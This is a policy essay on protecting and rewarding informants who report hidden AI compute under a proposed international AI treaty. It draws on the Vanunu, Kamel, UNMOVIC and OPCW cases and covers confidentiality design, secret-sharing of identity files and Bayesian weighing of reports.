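Mordechai Vanunu began work in 1976 as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site near Dimona. In 1986 he gave The Sunday Times photographs he had covertly taken there. On 30 September, five days before the newspaper ran its front-page story, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, drugged and abducted him. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026), an article for a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that Israel sentenced him to 18 years in prison, held him in solitary confinement for 11 of them, and has not allowed him to leave the country or speak to foreigners since his release in 2004.

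Vanunu had already left Israel when a woman working for Mossad persuaded him to travel from London to Rome, where agents seized him. He needed guards, and probably firm advice not to go, since a visa and a travel document would not have protected him.

Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu's photographs did not show a breach of it, and Israel had not promised to refrain from retaliating against such informants. An AI agreement would have the same weakness with states that stayed outside it. The MIRI draft's definition of an informant covers someone who reports a dangerous project in a non-member state, but only members would have obligations to her. They could give her asylum but could not hold her own government to a ban on retaliation.

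Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 with his brother and their wives. Officials in Baghdad did not know what he would tell the UN. Before UN inspectors had interviewed him, the officials led them to a farm he owned that was full of documents about banned weapons, and blamed him for hiding them. Iraq also admitted that it had loaded biological agents into weapons. A good part of the defection's value therefore came from Iraq's fear of what Kamel might say. A monitoring body might benefit similarly if a senior manager of a secret AI project escaped, even if the manager said little.

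Kamel was safe but isolated in Jordan. In February 1996 he accepted Saddam's promise of a pardon and went home. Gunmen from his own clan killed him within days, by most accounts with Saddam's approval. The draft's asylum clause would not have prevented this, because Kamel gave up his refuge voluntarily. A host country could make such a return less tempting by giving informants work, money and regular contact with relatives, and it should also warn them that a promised pardon may not be honored.

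### The offer to take Iraqi scientists abroad

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors a power that seemed to solve many of these problems. The IAEA and UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, could interview Iraqis without officials present and take them and their families out of the country for the interviews. The United States put "great weight" on this power, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the war that reported in 2016.

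The UN inspectors in Iraq never used their power to hold interviews abroad. TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that UNMOVIC planned to invite scientists to Cyprus within days. But on 7 March 2003, more than three months after inspections had resumed, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, still told the Council he would request such interviews "shortly". His statement appears with his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003). The Iraq Inquiry found that the IAEA had settled its arrangements for such interviews by the time inspections stopped. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

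Lack of time was only part of the reason. TIME noted that the resolution did not explain how to get scientists and their families out of Iraq. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix considered defectors a very important source but doubted from the beginning whether inspectors could take people abroad if the government was unwilling. MEED's *Blix and El-Baradei brief UN on weapons inspections process* (2003) reported that the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate told reporters "nobody is prepared to go outside". That may have been true, since a scientist who left would have had to decide which relatives to take, and those who stayed would have been at the government's mercy.

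Few scientists would talk privately even inside Iraq. When UN News published *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, UNMOVIC had requested 13 private interviews and held none. By 7 March it had asked 38 people, and 10 had agreed to its terms, seven of them in the previous week. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 14 interviews from 54 requests in total. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose. They at first refused to speak without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to be alone with inspectors but asked for a tape recording. Two eventually agreed to talk privately without a recording.

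A recording would have let a scientist prove to his government that he had revealed nothing. Iraq had reportedly discouraged private interviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, but by March it seemed to be encouraging scientists to accept interviews without officials or tape recorders. Blix still thought it was difficult to rule out undue influence on interviews held inside the country. The late rise in the number of scientists who accepted came as American and British forces were preparing to invade, which suggests that outside pressure on the government helped the scientists more than their formal right to privacy did.

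Many of the three-quarters of scientists who refused may have had nothing to reveal, since American search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion. The refusal rate therefore doesn't show how many scientists were too frightened to reveal hidden weapons. A scientist with no secrets had little to gain from a trip to Cyprus. The Americans might not believe he had none, and his own government might assume he had talked. Still, the IAEA said that most of the 17 interviews it conducted had significantly improved its understanding of Iraq's nuclear capabilities.

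An AI agreement could extend the idea of compulsory visits by requiring everyone on a list of experts to spend a few days abroad each year with their families, so that no one would be singled out. Governments would probably resist this strongly, because some of the experts might not come back.

### How often informants suffer

Vanunu and Kamel are extreme cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers more ordinary ones, sampled at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on most of them, using interviews and press reports to record 58 facts about each.

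Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The range reflects cases where the record was unclear. Harassment was the most common kind (27 to 37 per cent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). Four people (13 per cent) definitely received death threats, and the true figure could be as high as 23 per cent. Three of the four worked for private companies (an aircraft engine maker, a nuclear services firm and a Swiss bank), and the fourth was a UN official who had spoken out about the Sudanese government. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half the sample but helped 17 to 30 per cent.

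These percentages don't give a monitoring body much idea of what its own informants would face. Even if the sample represented all whistleblowers fairly, four cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of death threats anywhere from about 5 to 30 per cent. The sample also contains only people who became well known and whose reports got through. Retaliation makes a story more newsworthy, which probably pushes the figures up, but someone whom a government silenced before she could reach a journalist would not be on either list. And 73 per cent of the cases took place in the United States, where whistleblowers can turn to courts and newspapers. The rate could be much higher for people who expose secret projects in authoritarian states.

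Beri and Baker acknowledge most of these limits. They think the bias is worst for anonymity, which only four people in the sample sought. Two of those four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. Beri and Baker also suggest that going public may protect a whistleblower because everyone can then see any retaliation. An informant might be safer if the monitoring body announced her name in a country whose government cares about its reputation, but in another country the announcement could get her killed, so she should decide whether to be named.

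In the study, fear of retaliation was a discouraging factor in at least 43 per cent of cases, and doubt that anyone would act was one in at least 40 per cent. These people reported anyway, so the fears of those who stayed silent were probably stronger. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for people in physical danger. They also recommend offering foreign informants S visas, which the United States gives to people who help its criminal investigations.

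### Paying for reports

A monitoring body could also pay informants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the whistleblower programme of the SEC, the US securities regulator, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A survey of whistleblower laws on Mondaq (2026) describes similar schemes. The US tax authority pays 15 to 30 per cent, and in 2024 it paid $123.5 million out of $474.7 million collected through tips. In November 2025, Britain began offering up to 30 per cent in large tax cases.

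Rewards probably do bring in more reports. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, found that people are more likely to report wrongdoing if they can earn money by it, but found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens their moral reasons for reporting. In a separate study, pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to collect 15 to 25 per cent of any money recovered named integrity, justice and altruism as their top three motives. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, but the answers suggest that someone can be motivated by both money and conscience.

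It is much less clear whether rewards improve the quality of reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. That ratio understates the value of the tips, since an award requires a sanction of at least $1 million and may concern a tip from years earlier, but it does show how much sorting the staff have to do. Critics say 30 to 50 people do this work, which would mean at least 500 tips each per year. These figures don't show how good the tips would have been without rewards.

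Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if investigators rarely believe them. That is reasonable for the SEC, which can close a bad case quietly. A monitoring body might send foreign inspectors to a military site on a false tip, so it would have less room for error, even if it paid only for confirmed reports.

The larger difficulty is funding the rewards. The SEC pays its awards from the money it collects from wrongdoers. The MIRI draft gives its agency no power to fine anyone, but the Council can make a violator give up AI hardware, and the agency could sell the chips to monitored data centres. A thousand H100s would cost around $30 million at the 2025 price, so an award of 10 to 30 per cent would be $3 million to $9 million, or less once the chips had aged. Members could also contribute to a fund. The US State Department already offers rewards from public money, including up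 to $5 million for information about how North Korea evades sanctions.

Rewarding informants with a share of the hardware would give them almost nothing for reporting secret research on a single server, though such research may be as dangerous as a large training run. A fixed reward from a fund would avoid this problem but could tempt people to stage violations. If the body paid $5 million for any illegal cluster, a company could hide 17 H100s, which would cost a little over $500,000, have an employee report them, and share the reward. Beri and Baker warn about the same kind of collusion and advise keeping the reward below the sanction. The body could follow this advice by paying less for small clusters and refusing to pay anyone who helped plan the violation.

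Even a large reward may not persuade the people with the most to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, around half of it in shares. If such an engineer thought she had a 10 per cent chance of collecting $5 million, the offer would be worth $500,000 to her on average, less than a year's pay. The same offer would make more difference to a lower-paid worker, such as an electrician. For someone in an authoritarian country, guaranteed visas for her family may be worth more than any sum the body could afford. She would also need help as soon as she fled, long before an inspection had confirmed her report.

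Scher and colleagues leave rewards for informants out of their draft. They say that states could offer them, but warn that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". But a member state has agreed to be reported on, and has promised not to build forbidden data centres or punish anyone who reveals them, so an informant who does so is holding her country to its word. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that leaders publicly encourage whistleblowers and declare forbidden research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. One precedent is a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An engineer who could point to an order like that would be much harder to portray as a traitor.

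This reply justifies protecting informants better than it justifies paying them. A government can agree that its citizens may report violations without agreeing that foreigners may offer them millions to do so. The payments would look even worse if they came from a rival's intelligence budget, or if the informant disclosed military secrets as well as the data centre's location. A treaty could meet much of the objection by having the body, rather than individual states, replace lost earnings and pay for resettlement, with nothing extra for information that an inspection doesn't need. Larger rewards might bring in more reports, but governments would find this arrangement easier to sign.

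## Keeping reports and identities secret inside the body

Asylum and compensation help an informant after her government has identified her, but she will be much safer if the monitoring body keeps her identity secret.

Suppose an engineer on a secret project reports that about 1,000 AI chips are running in an old textile warehouse. An intake officer opens the report, an analyst compares it with satellite images, the analyst's manager approves the assessment, and the Executive Council discusses what to do. By then perhaps 20 people have read some version of it, and any of them could leak it.

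State hackers need to reach only one of the computers that hold a copy of a report. A seconded official (one on loan from a government) could photograph it for the ministry that will decide on his next promotion. A careless analyst might help identify the source by asking a colleague about a cooling fault that only 40 people know about. Members of the Council may have a right to read the report.

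### Rules written to protect states

Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of international organisations have some process for keeping sensitive information confidential. The IAEA's process starts with paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for its standard safeguards agreement. This paragraph requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information that it learns through safeguards. The agency may not pass this information to other states, but it can give its Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments, specific information about a state when its safeguards work requires it.

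The agency's internal rules are stricter about its staff. Under the regime the Board approved in 1997, people may see safeguards information only if their duties require it. An IAEA statement republished by the Acronym Institute linked the new rules to the sensitivity of the inspection powers the agency was then gaining. By 2014 the IAEA kept safeguards files on a separate network, logged all activity there and encrypted portable devices. Staff locked classified papers in safes. They signed a confidentiality undertaking before they saw any information and again when they left. But the agency also wanted information to be available for joint analysis, which requires giving specialists access to it.

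The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has published more detailed rules. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it binds every member state. The OPCW (2017) revised a longer policy that explains how staff should apply the annex. Staff sort confidential information into three levels, store it under codes that hide which facility it concerns, and record who has had access to each item, with the date and time. A second, senior member of staff must normally agree before anyone copies the most sensitive material, and each copy gets a number.

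A monitoring body could adopt most of these precautions unchanged. But the OPCW designed them to keep a state's secrets from outsiders, so some of the rules would harm an informant, who needs protection from the state itself.

The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. This gives the government time to object if it suspects the employee of spying. If an AI monitoring body applied the same rule to a report about a hidden training run, the notice would tell the country which analyst was about to work on its file. The run might also finish in 23 days, before the analyst was allowed to start.

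The OPCW may release information if the state it refers to agrees. An informant's report refers to the government she is accusing, so the OPCW could publish it with that government's consent but without hers. The annex defines confidential information mainly by the harm its disclosure would do to a state or to the working of the treaty. The 2017 policy also mentions harm to a state's nationals, which at least gives the director-general a reason to protect an informant.

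### What can happen to someone who leaks

When a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate, and he can suspend a suspect or cut off the suspect's access in the meantime. An accidental disclosure counts as a breach even if it does no damage. Staff can also break the rules by creating a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing gets out.

Serving OPCW staff face disciplinary measures under the staff rules. Former staff can receive a written censure, be banned from future employment at the OPCW, or lose financial entitlements such as those in its provident fund. These penalties might make an analyst more careful, but they would hardly deter a spy, whose government can easily replace the money.

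Only a national court can send a leaker to prison. Officials of international organisations normally have immunity from prosecution for their official acts, so the organisation may have to waive it before a court can act. The OPCW's director-general can do this for a serious breach, once he has established who was responsible and that the leak caused damage. The leak must also be a crime under some country's law. In 1995 an expert group of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW wanted member states to study whether their courts could act in such cases. The states now have a duty to take legal action "to the extent possible", which leaves them wide discretion not to act. Scher and colleagues write that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but those penalties also depend on national law. A seconded official who leaked to his own government and has since returned home is very unlikely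 to be tried.

The treaty should require every member to make it a crime to reveal an informant's identity, and it should let an independent panel waive immunity for that offence alone. Abolishing immunity entirely would be a mistake, because a government could then arrest an analyst to make him name an informant.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also set up a commission to settle disputes over breaches of confidentiality. Its 20 members, four from each of five regions, first met in September 1997. The commission tries mediation, and if that fails it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states can agree to accept its decision as binding, but an individual cannot bring a case. Under the annex, the organisation is also not liable for breaches by its staff. If someone at a similarly designed AI body exposed the engineer, she would have no right to a hearing or compensation there.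 But her government could complain that the body had leaked information about the government's warehouse.

### Spies, hackers and dissenting inspectors

UNSCOM relied on governments for much of its staff and equipment as well as its intelligence on Iraq. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had exploited this. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites sent their pictures by radio, and American technicians had hidden equipment in the relay system to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to The Washington Post, they did this without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM had also run its own eavesdropping operation to find out how Iraq was concealing weapons, and American officials said they had been helping with that search.

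For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and the revelations made the charge much harder to dismiss. UNSCOM's inspectors had left the country in December 1998 and never went back. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly as UN staff. An AI monitoring body should also directly employ everyone who runs the systems that hold reports, and should refuse any equipment that its own engineers can't take apart.

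The OPCW's attackers came from outside the organisation. On 13 April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park next to the OPCW's headquarters. Their hired car contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks. They were also carrying train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez does analysis for the OPCW. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and was about to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Netherlands expelled the men and, in October, made the case public. Russia called their trip routine.

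A separate network like the IAEA's makes such attacks harder, but attackers can still look for a badly configured laptop or a less careful contractor. The body should therefore keep informants' names on a computer that has no network hardware and never send them to a contractor.

The Douma investigation led to a different kind of breach. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the attack there, which killed more than 40 people. In May a leaked assessment by an OPCW engineer argued that two gas cylinders found at the site were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which mattered because only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft. Later leaks included a complaint by another inspector that managers had removed or distorted findings in an early draft. He and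 his supporters argued that the organisation had suppressed doubts about whether chlorine had caused the deaths.

The OPCW's inquiry concluded in February 2020 that both men had deliberately breached confidentiality. The director-general said one had played only a minor supporting role and the other had left before most of the analysis took place. In his view, they could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

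The later team had far more evidence than the engineer, which is a good reason to prefer its conclusion. But readers of the 2019 report couldn't tell that staff had disagreed, so when the documents leaked, Russia and Syria could present them as proof of a cover-up. A monitoring body should let any analyst attach a signed dissent to an assessment, and a reviewer from outside the team should have to answer it in writing before the Council decides. The accused state would certainly quote the dissent, but it would do less damage attached to the assessment than in a newspaper a year later. The dissenter should also work from a version of the report that doesn't identify the informant, so that the informant is safe even if the dissenter goes to the press.

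### The conflict in the MIRI draft

Under the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could learn informants' identities without a leak. Paragraph 2(c) of *Article X* requires the Coalition Technical Body to protect those identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. But under paragraph 4(b), the body must give both governments everything it receives or generates, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them.

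Scher and colleagues included paragraph 4(b) because they expect both countries to insist on verification based on their own analysis. Neither would want to rely on a summary that the other's officials might have influenced.

A lawyer could try to reconcile the two paragraphs by arguing that 2(c) takes priority because its promise is more specific. Paragraph 4(b) also refers to information "relevant to compliance", and an informant's name arguably has no bearing on whether the chips exist. But another lawyer could reply that the draft punishes only unauthorised disclosure, and that 4(b) authorises disclosing the name. Even if the first lawyer won, the body would withhold only the informant's name and would still have to hand over what she wrote.

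Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer is one of 200 people on a secret project run by one of these two governments, and that she reports it anonymously:

1. She sends her message at 21.40 on a Tuesday. She mentions a cooling fault to show that she knows the building.
2. The body gives both governments the full text and the time it arrived.
3. Her government lists everyone who knew about the fault, which leaves 40 suspects.
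4. Nobody can take a phone into the building, so investigators use badge records to eliminate anyone who was inside at 21.40. This rules out 40 per cent of the suspects and leaves 24.
5. The analyst sends her two questions on different days. The times of her replies eliminate the same proportion each time, which leaves 14 suspects and then nine.
6. The analyst asks when the repairs will finish. The body generated this question, so her government receives it too, possibly before she next logs in. Managers give each of the nine a different date, and her answer contains the one they gave her.

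The body has not broken its promise in 2(c), because it never knew who she was. The method does depend on cooperation between the officials who receive the file and those who run the project. A law could forbid this, but a government already hiding a data centre might well ignore it.

Paragraph 4(b) would also deter intelligence services, because a French report about an American laboratory would go straight to Washington, even if France had supplied it under originator control.

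### Ways to resolve it

| Remedy | What it hides from her government | What may still expose her | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep identity data outside the shared record | Name, contact details, job | Wording, timing and rare facts | The analyst can't check her background himself |
| Paraphrase the report | Wording, attachments, unnecessary details | Facts that the case depends on and few people know | Mistakes, and weaker evidence |
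| Delay it | The times when she wrote | The content | Days, when the run may last three weeks |
| Ask for her consent | Anything she asks to remove | Risks she doesn't know about | Waiting for her to log in |
| Use a separate intake office | The original report | Whatever the office passes on | An extra step, and an obvious target for spies |

Keeping identity data separate does little to protect someone who reports anonymously, because the clues to her identity are in the report itself. Paraphrasing or delaying the report would protect her more, but both count as filtering or withholding, which 4(b) forbids once the Coalition Technical Body has the report. Someone else would therefore have to receive the report first and paraphrase or delay it before passing it on.

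A legally separate intake office could do that without any change to 4(b). But the US and Chinese governments might see this as a trick, and they would be partly right. It would be more honest to amend 4(b) to exclude informants' identities and any detail that the intake office believes could reveal them.

The two governments could object that an office with this power might hide whatever it liked, or make up reports. They could jointly choose a few reviewers from other countries to compare the edited versions with the originals. The reviewers could report a distortion but could not copy a file.

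Another option is to send the original report only to the government that the informant isn't accusing. American analysts would see raw reports about China and Chinese analysts would see raw reports about the United States, which would preserve much of the independent checking that Scher and colleagues want. But the engineer's main rival government would then have her exact words and might leak them for its own purposes, and her own government would find it easier to call her a spy. An intake office seems the better solution, though it will only work if both powers agree to see less than they would under the draft.

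### A workable design

The intake office could be small, with perhaps ten people whom the body employs directly. As soon as they open a report, they split it into an identity file and a content file, linked by a case number. The identity file holds the original message and attachments, the exact times, the key to the sender's inbox and the sender's name if she gave one. The content file holds the facts in the office's own words, such as the address, the number of chips and whether the sender saw them herself. Splitting the report might take a day, and the analyst cannot examine an original photograph. An image specialist inside the office could answer his questions about it, but he would have to trust the answers without checking them himself.

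The office then shows the sender the edited version through her inbox and gives her up to two days to change it. She may not log in again, so the submission form should ask in advance what she wants to happen if she doesn't. The office tells the analyst only the week her report arrived, and it holds each of her later replies for a random period of up to a day. He can still ask follow-up questions, but a conversation that would take an hour by phone might take a week.

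Nobody should be able to open the identity file alone. The office can encrypt it and divide the key among several officers, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, if the key is 5 and any two of three officers should be able to recover it, a computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. Each officer receives one of the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two officers can redraw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 5. One officer alone learns nothing about the key, since lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three officers, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that the size of a share gives no hint about the key.

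Suppose that a hostile intelligence service has a 5 per cent chance of getting any one officer's share, and that each officer is away one day in ten:

| Who can open the file | Chance that the hostile service can | Chance that the office can on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 5% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 99% |
| All five together | Less than 0.0001% | 59% |

Requiring three of five officers to combine their shares is safer and more convenient than relying on one person. The figures hold only if the officers' risks are independent, which they would not be if the officers kept their shares on the same system or two of them came from the same country. The officers should combine their shares only on the computer without network hardware, because anyone who controlled the machine they used could read the name.

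Access logs can help the body find a spy after he has read a file, though they can't stop him from reading it. An auditor outside the intake office should keep the logs, so that nobody in the office can erase an entry. The office could also plant a few invented identity files that no one has any reason to open. Logging takes almost no time, but it may make analysts reluctant to look at files that turn out to matter. The logs are also sensitive, since a government that saw a burst of activity on its country's files would know that a report had arrived.

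The body should keep seconded officials and nationals of the accused state away from identity files. Nationality is a crude test of loyalty, but the intake office needs so few people that it can be strict. It could tell member states once a year who works there and hear any objections then, rather than giving 30 days' notice before each new clearance, as the OPCW does. American and Chinese specialists know more about AI hardware than almost anyone else, so barring them from the content files too would seriously weaken the analysis. They could work on the edited versions.

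Finally, each identity file needs a deletion date that also covers backups, perhaps six months after the case closes. The OPCW's individual secrecy agreements cover staff for only five years after they leave, while an informant's relatives may be at risk for decades. But once the file is deleted, the body can't ask the informant about a new lead, and she might be unable to prove that she was an informant if her government arrests her.

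The office can reduce the second problem by giving her a long random code before it deletes her name. It keeps only a hash of the name and code together, which nobody can feasibly reverse. If she is arrested, someone she trusts can produce the code, and the body can recalculate the hash to confirm that she reported. Someone who stole the hash couldn't test the project's 200 names against it without the code. An anonymous sender could make the hash herself and include it in her first message.

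Editing the report and getting the sender's consent would take up to three days of a training run that might last 23. The warehouse's address is the safest detail to share and the one inspectors need first, so in an urgent case the office could forward it within hours, if the sender had agreed to this on the form, and send the other facts later.

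## Weighing a report

The engineer reports to the analyst that about 1,000 H100s have been running in an old textile warehouse since 4 May. He doesn't know who she is, and the body has never heard from her before. If he misjudges her report, inspectors may search an innocent building or the training run may finish.

### Questions he can ask at his desk

An analyst should ask whether the sender could have known what she reports. An engineer who installed the chips would know roughly how many there were, but probably not which minister had approved them. If she names him, the analyst should ask how she found out. He should also give less weight to what she only heard, because information usually becomes less reliable as people pass it on. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of how intelligence services treat human sources, estimates the loss by multiplying the reliability of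 each step. If a colleague passes on a fact with a reliability of 0.5 and the engineer repeats it with a reliability of 0.9, the result by this method has a reliability of 0.45.

The account should also be internally consistent and physically possible. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them, with their servers and cooling, need very roughly 1.5 megawatts. An old textile mill might have a supply that large, but a plain storage building wouldn't. The claimed timing should also fit the number of chips. If 1,000 chips need a little over three weeks to reach the banned level, 100 chips would need about 230 days. A sender who claims that 100 chips will finish such a run in a month is wrong about something, but may have miscounted honestly.

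If the chips are there, somebody must have bought them, the building's electricity use must have risen around the beginning of May, and the heat must be going somewhere. The analyst should write these predictions down before he looks for evidence, or almost anything he finds will seem to fit. He should also prefer predictions that would probably fail if the report were false. Lorries outside a warehouse are weak evidence because they would probably be there anyway.

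The analyst should also consider who gains if the body believes the report. It might be a rival government, a competitor, or an employee who wants revenge or a reward. Even the accused state might gain by sending a false tip about an innocent warehouse, because the body may hesitate over the next tip after inspectors find nothing. But nearly every informant has some motive, and an angry employee can be right, so the analyst should use motive to estimate how often a report like this would arrive if nothing were wrong.

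### The Admiralty code

Many intelligence services summarise such judgements with a letter and a number. The British Admiralty's intelligence division developed the system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
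| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's record, and the number reflects how well the claim fits what the service already knows. Analysts are supposed to judge them separately, so an improbable report from a usually reliable agent is graded B5.

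Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 American army captains to turn the grades into probabilities. They largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on the probability each one stood for. On average they took "possibly true" to mean about 60 per cent, but individual answers ran from 40 to 80 per cent. Samet had excluded 12 other captains because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results may understate how much people disagree.

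Only ten of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent, as the army's manual required. The other 27 expected a B source to produce information graded 2 and a C source to produce information graded 3. These were students near the end of an intelligence course, and 16 had never used the scales before it, but the same habit appears in the field. Samet cites an army exercise in which B2 made up nearly three-quarters of the grades. B2 is a safe choice because it suggests that a report is worth reading without committing anyone very far, but it gives the reader almost no help in choosing between reports.

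Professional analysts don't do much better. When researchers tested 74 Canadian and British analysts, only 62 per cent said they knew the scales. On average, the group thought an E1 item slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5 item, but the order reversed when one word in the question was changed to ask about trustworthiness instead of accuracy.

*From Unreliable Sources* raises a deeper objection, that the code lists the letter and the number side by side without combining them. The letter roughly describes how likely the source is to pass on the truth, and the number roughly describes how likely the claim was before the report. An analyst needs to combine the two to work out how likely the claim is now. Samet suggested replacing the grades with a single probability based on all the available information, including the source's record. A monitoring body could keep the letter as a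 note on the source and require the probability as well.

### A sender with no record

The engineer gets an F because the body has never used her as a source before. An F means that her reliability is unknown, not that it is poor. Someone on a secret project may write only once, so a body that ignored first-time senders would miss most of the people it was set up to hear from.

A source's good record is weaker evidence than it looks. *From Unreliable Sources* warns that an adversary can feed an intelligence service true but trivial information for years and then slip in one damaging lie. A state could direct a false informant to report a few small violations accurately in order to earn an A for reliability.

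When the sender is unknown, the analyst has to rely on the report's content. Precise, checkable details help, especially ones that an outsider couldn't have guessed. Agreement between unknown senders can help even more. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of asking two people for a seven-digit code that neither can remember. If they both guess and their numbers match, luck is a very poor explanation, because random guesses would match only once in ten million tries. Luck would also be a poor explanation if two anonymous senders separately named the same warehouse out of thousands in the country. But the analyst would first have to rule out a shared origin. Both senders might have read a rumour on a local website, just as the two people guessing the code might both have remembered a taxi company's number.

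### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a report should change the probability of a violation. In its simplest form it uses odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the violation is real than if it is not.

Suppose that before any report arrives, the body thinks there is a 1 per cent probability that a country is hiding a cluster of chips, which gives odds of 1 to 99. It estimates that a report like the engineer's would arrive only 60 per cent of the time if the cluster existed, since insiders often stay silent, and 5 per cent of the time if it didn't, through error or malice. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5 = 12.

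1. After the report, the odds are 12 to 99. The probability is 12 ÷ (12 + 99), or about 11 per cent.
2. A second, independent report of equal strength multiplies the odds by 12 again. They become 144 to 99, and the probability is about 59 per cent.

The first result is low because clusters of this kind are rare in the example. A report is 12 times as likely to arrive when the violation is real, but false reports about innocent countries still outnumber true ones. On average, Samet's captains gave a B2 report an 81 per cent chance of being true. In the example, the probability of a violation is below that even after two good reports.

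The answer depends heavily on the analyst's starting probability. Two independent reports raise a starting probability of 0.1 per cent to 13 per cent, and one of 5 per cent to 88 per cent. American and Chinese analysts could agree on the strength of every report about a Chinese project and still reach opposite conclusions, because they trusted China to different degrees beforehand.

A motive to invent reports raises the 5 per cent chance of receiving one when there is no violation. If a rival government had good reason to invent them, that chance might be 30 per cent. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and one report would raise the probability of a violation only from 1 to 2 per cent.

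Nobody knows the real frequencies for AI violations, so the calculation relies on guesses. It is still useful because analysts have to state whether they disagree about how likely the country was to commit a violation before the report arrived, or about how strong the report is as evidence.

### When two reports are really one

A second report adds nothing if it only repeats the first. The same electrician may have told his story to two intelligence services, or one service may have passed it to the other. The second report would then have arrived whether or not the story was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 11 per cent.

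Usually the analyst won't know whether he has a repeat. Let r be the chance that the second report is one, and assume that a repeat always arrives once the first report exists. The likelihood ratio of the second report is then

(r + (1 − r) × 0.60) ÷ (r + (1 − r) × 0.05)

| Chance that the second report is a repeat | Its likelihood ratio | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 59% |
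| 10% | 4.4 | 35% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 16% |
| 100% | 1 | 11% |

Even a small chance that one report repeats another makes their agreement much weaker evidence, because a single false claim can reach the body twice far more easily than two independent sources can make the same false claim.

Originator control makes it hard to find out whether two services' reports came from the same person, because the analyst can't show one service's report to the other and ask. The services may not know either, because someone selling a story can use two names, and an ally may have removed any mention of where the story came from before passing it on.

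The body could ask every service whether it collected the report itself or got it from another service. The answer would reveal fairly little. For important cases, an officer whom both services trusted could compare their sources and tell the analyst only "same", "different" or "unknown". Some services would refuse even that. Until the analyst has an answer, he should be wary of counting the second report at all.

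### The Niger documents

The claim that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger shows why it is worth asking whether reports that agree come from the same source. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* describes two early CIA reports. In October 2001 the agency reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. In February 2002 it added more details, including a supposedly word-for-word text of the agreement. Both reports came from the same foreign service, which news accounts identified as Italy's, so the second did not independently confirm the first, though its details may have made it seem to.

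France also suspected that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. According to a Senate report quoted by Talking Points Memo, the American government learned on 4 March 2003 that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents that the United States had given the IAEA. The apparent agreement between several governments depended heavily on one set of documents.

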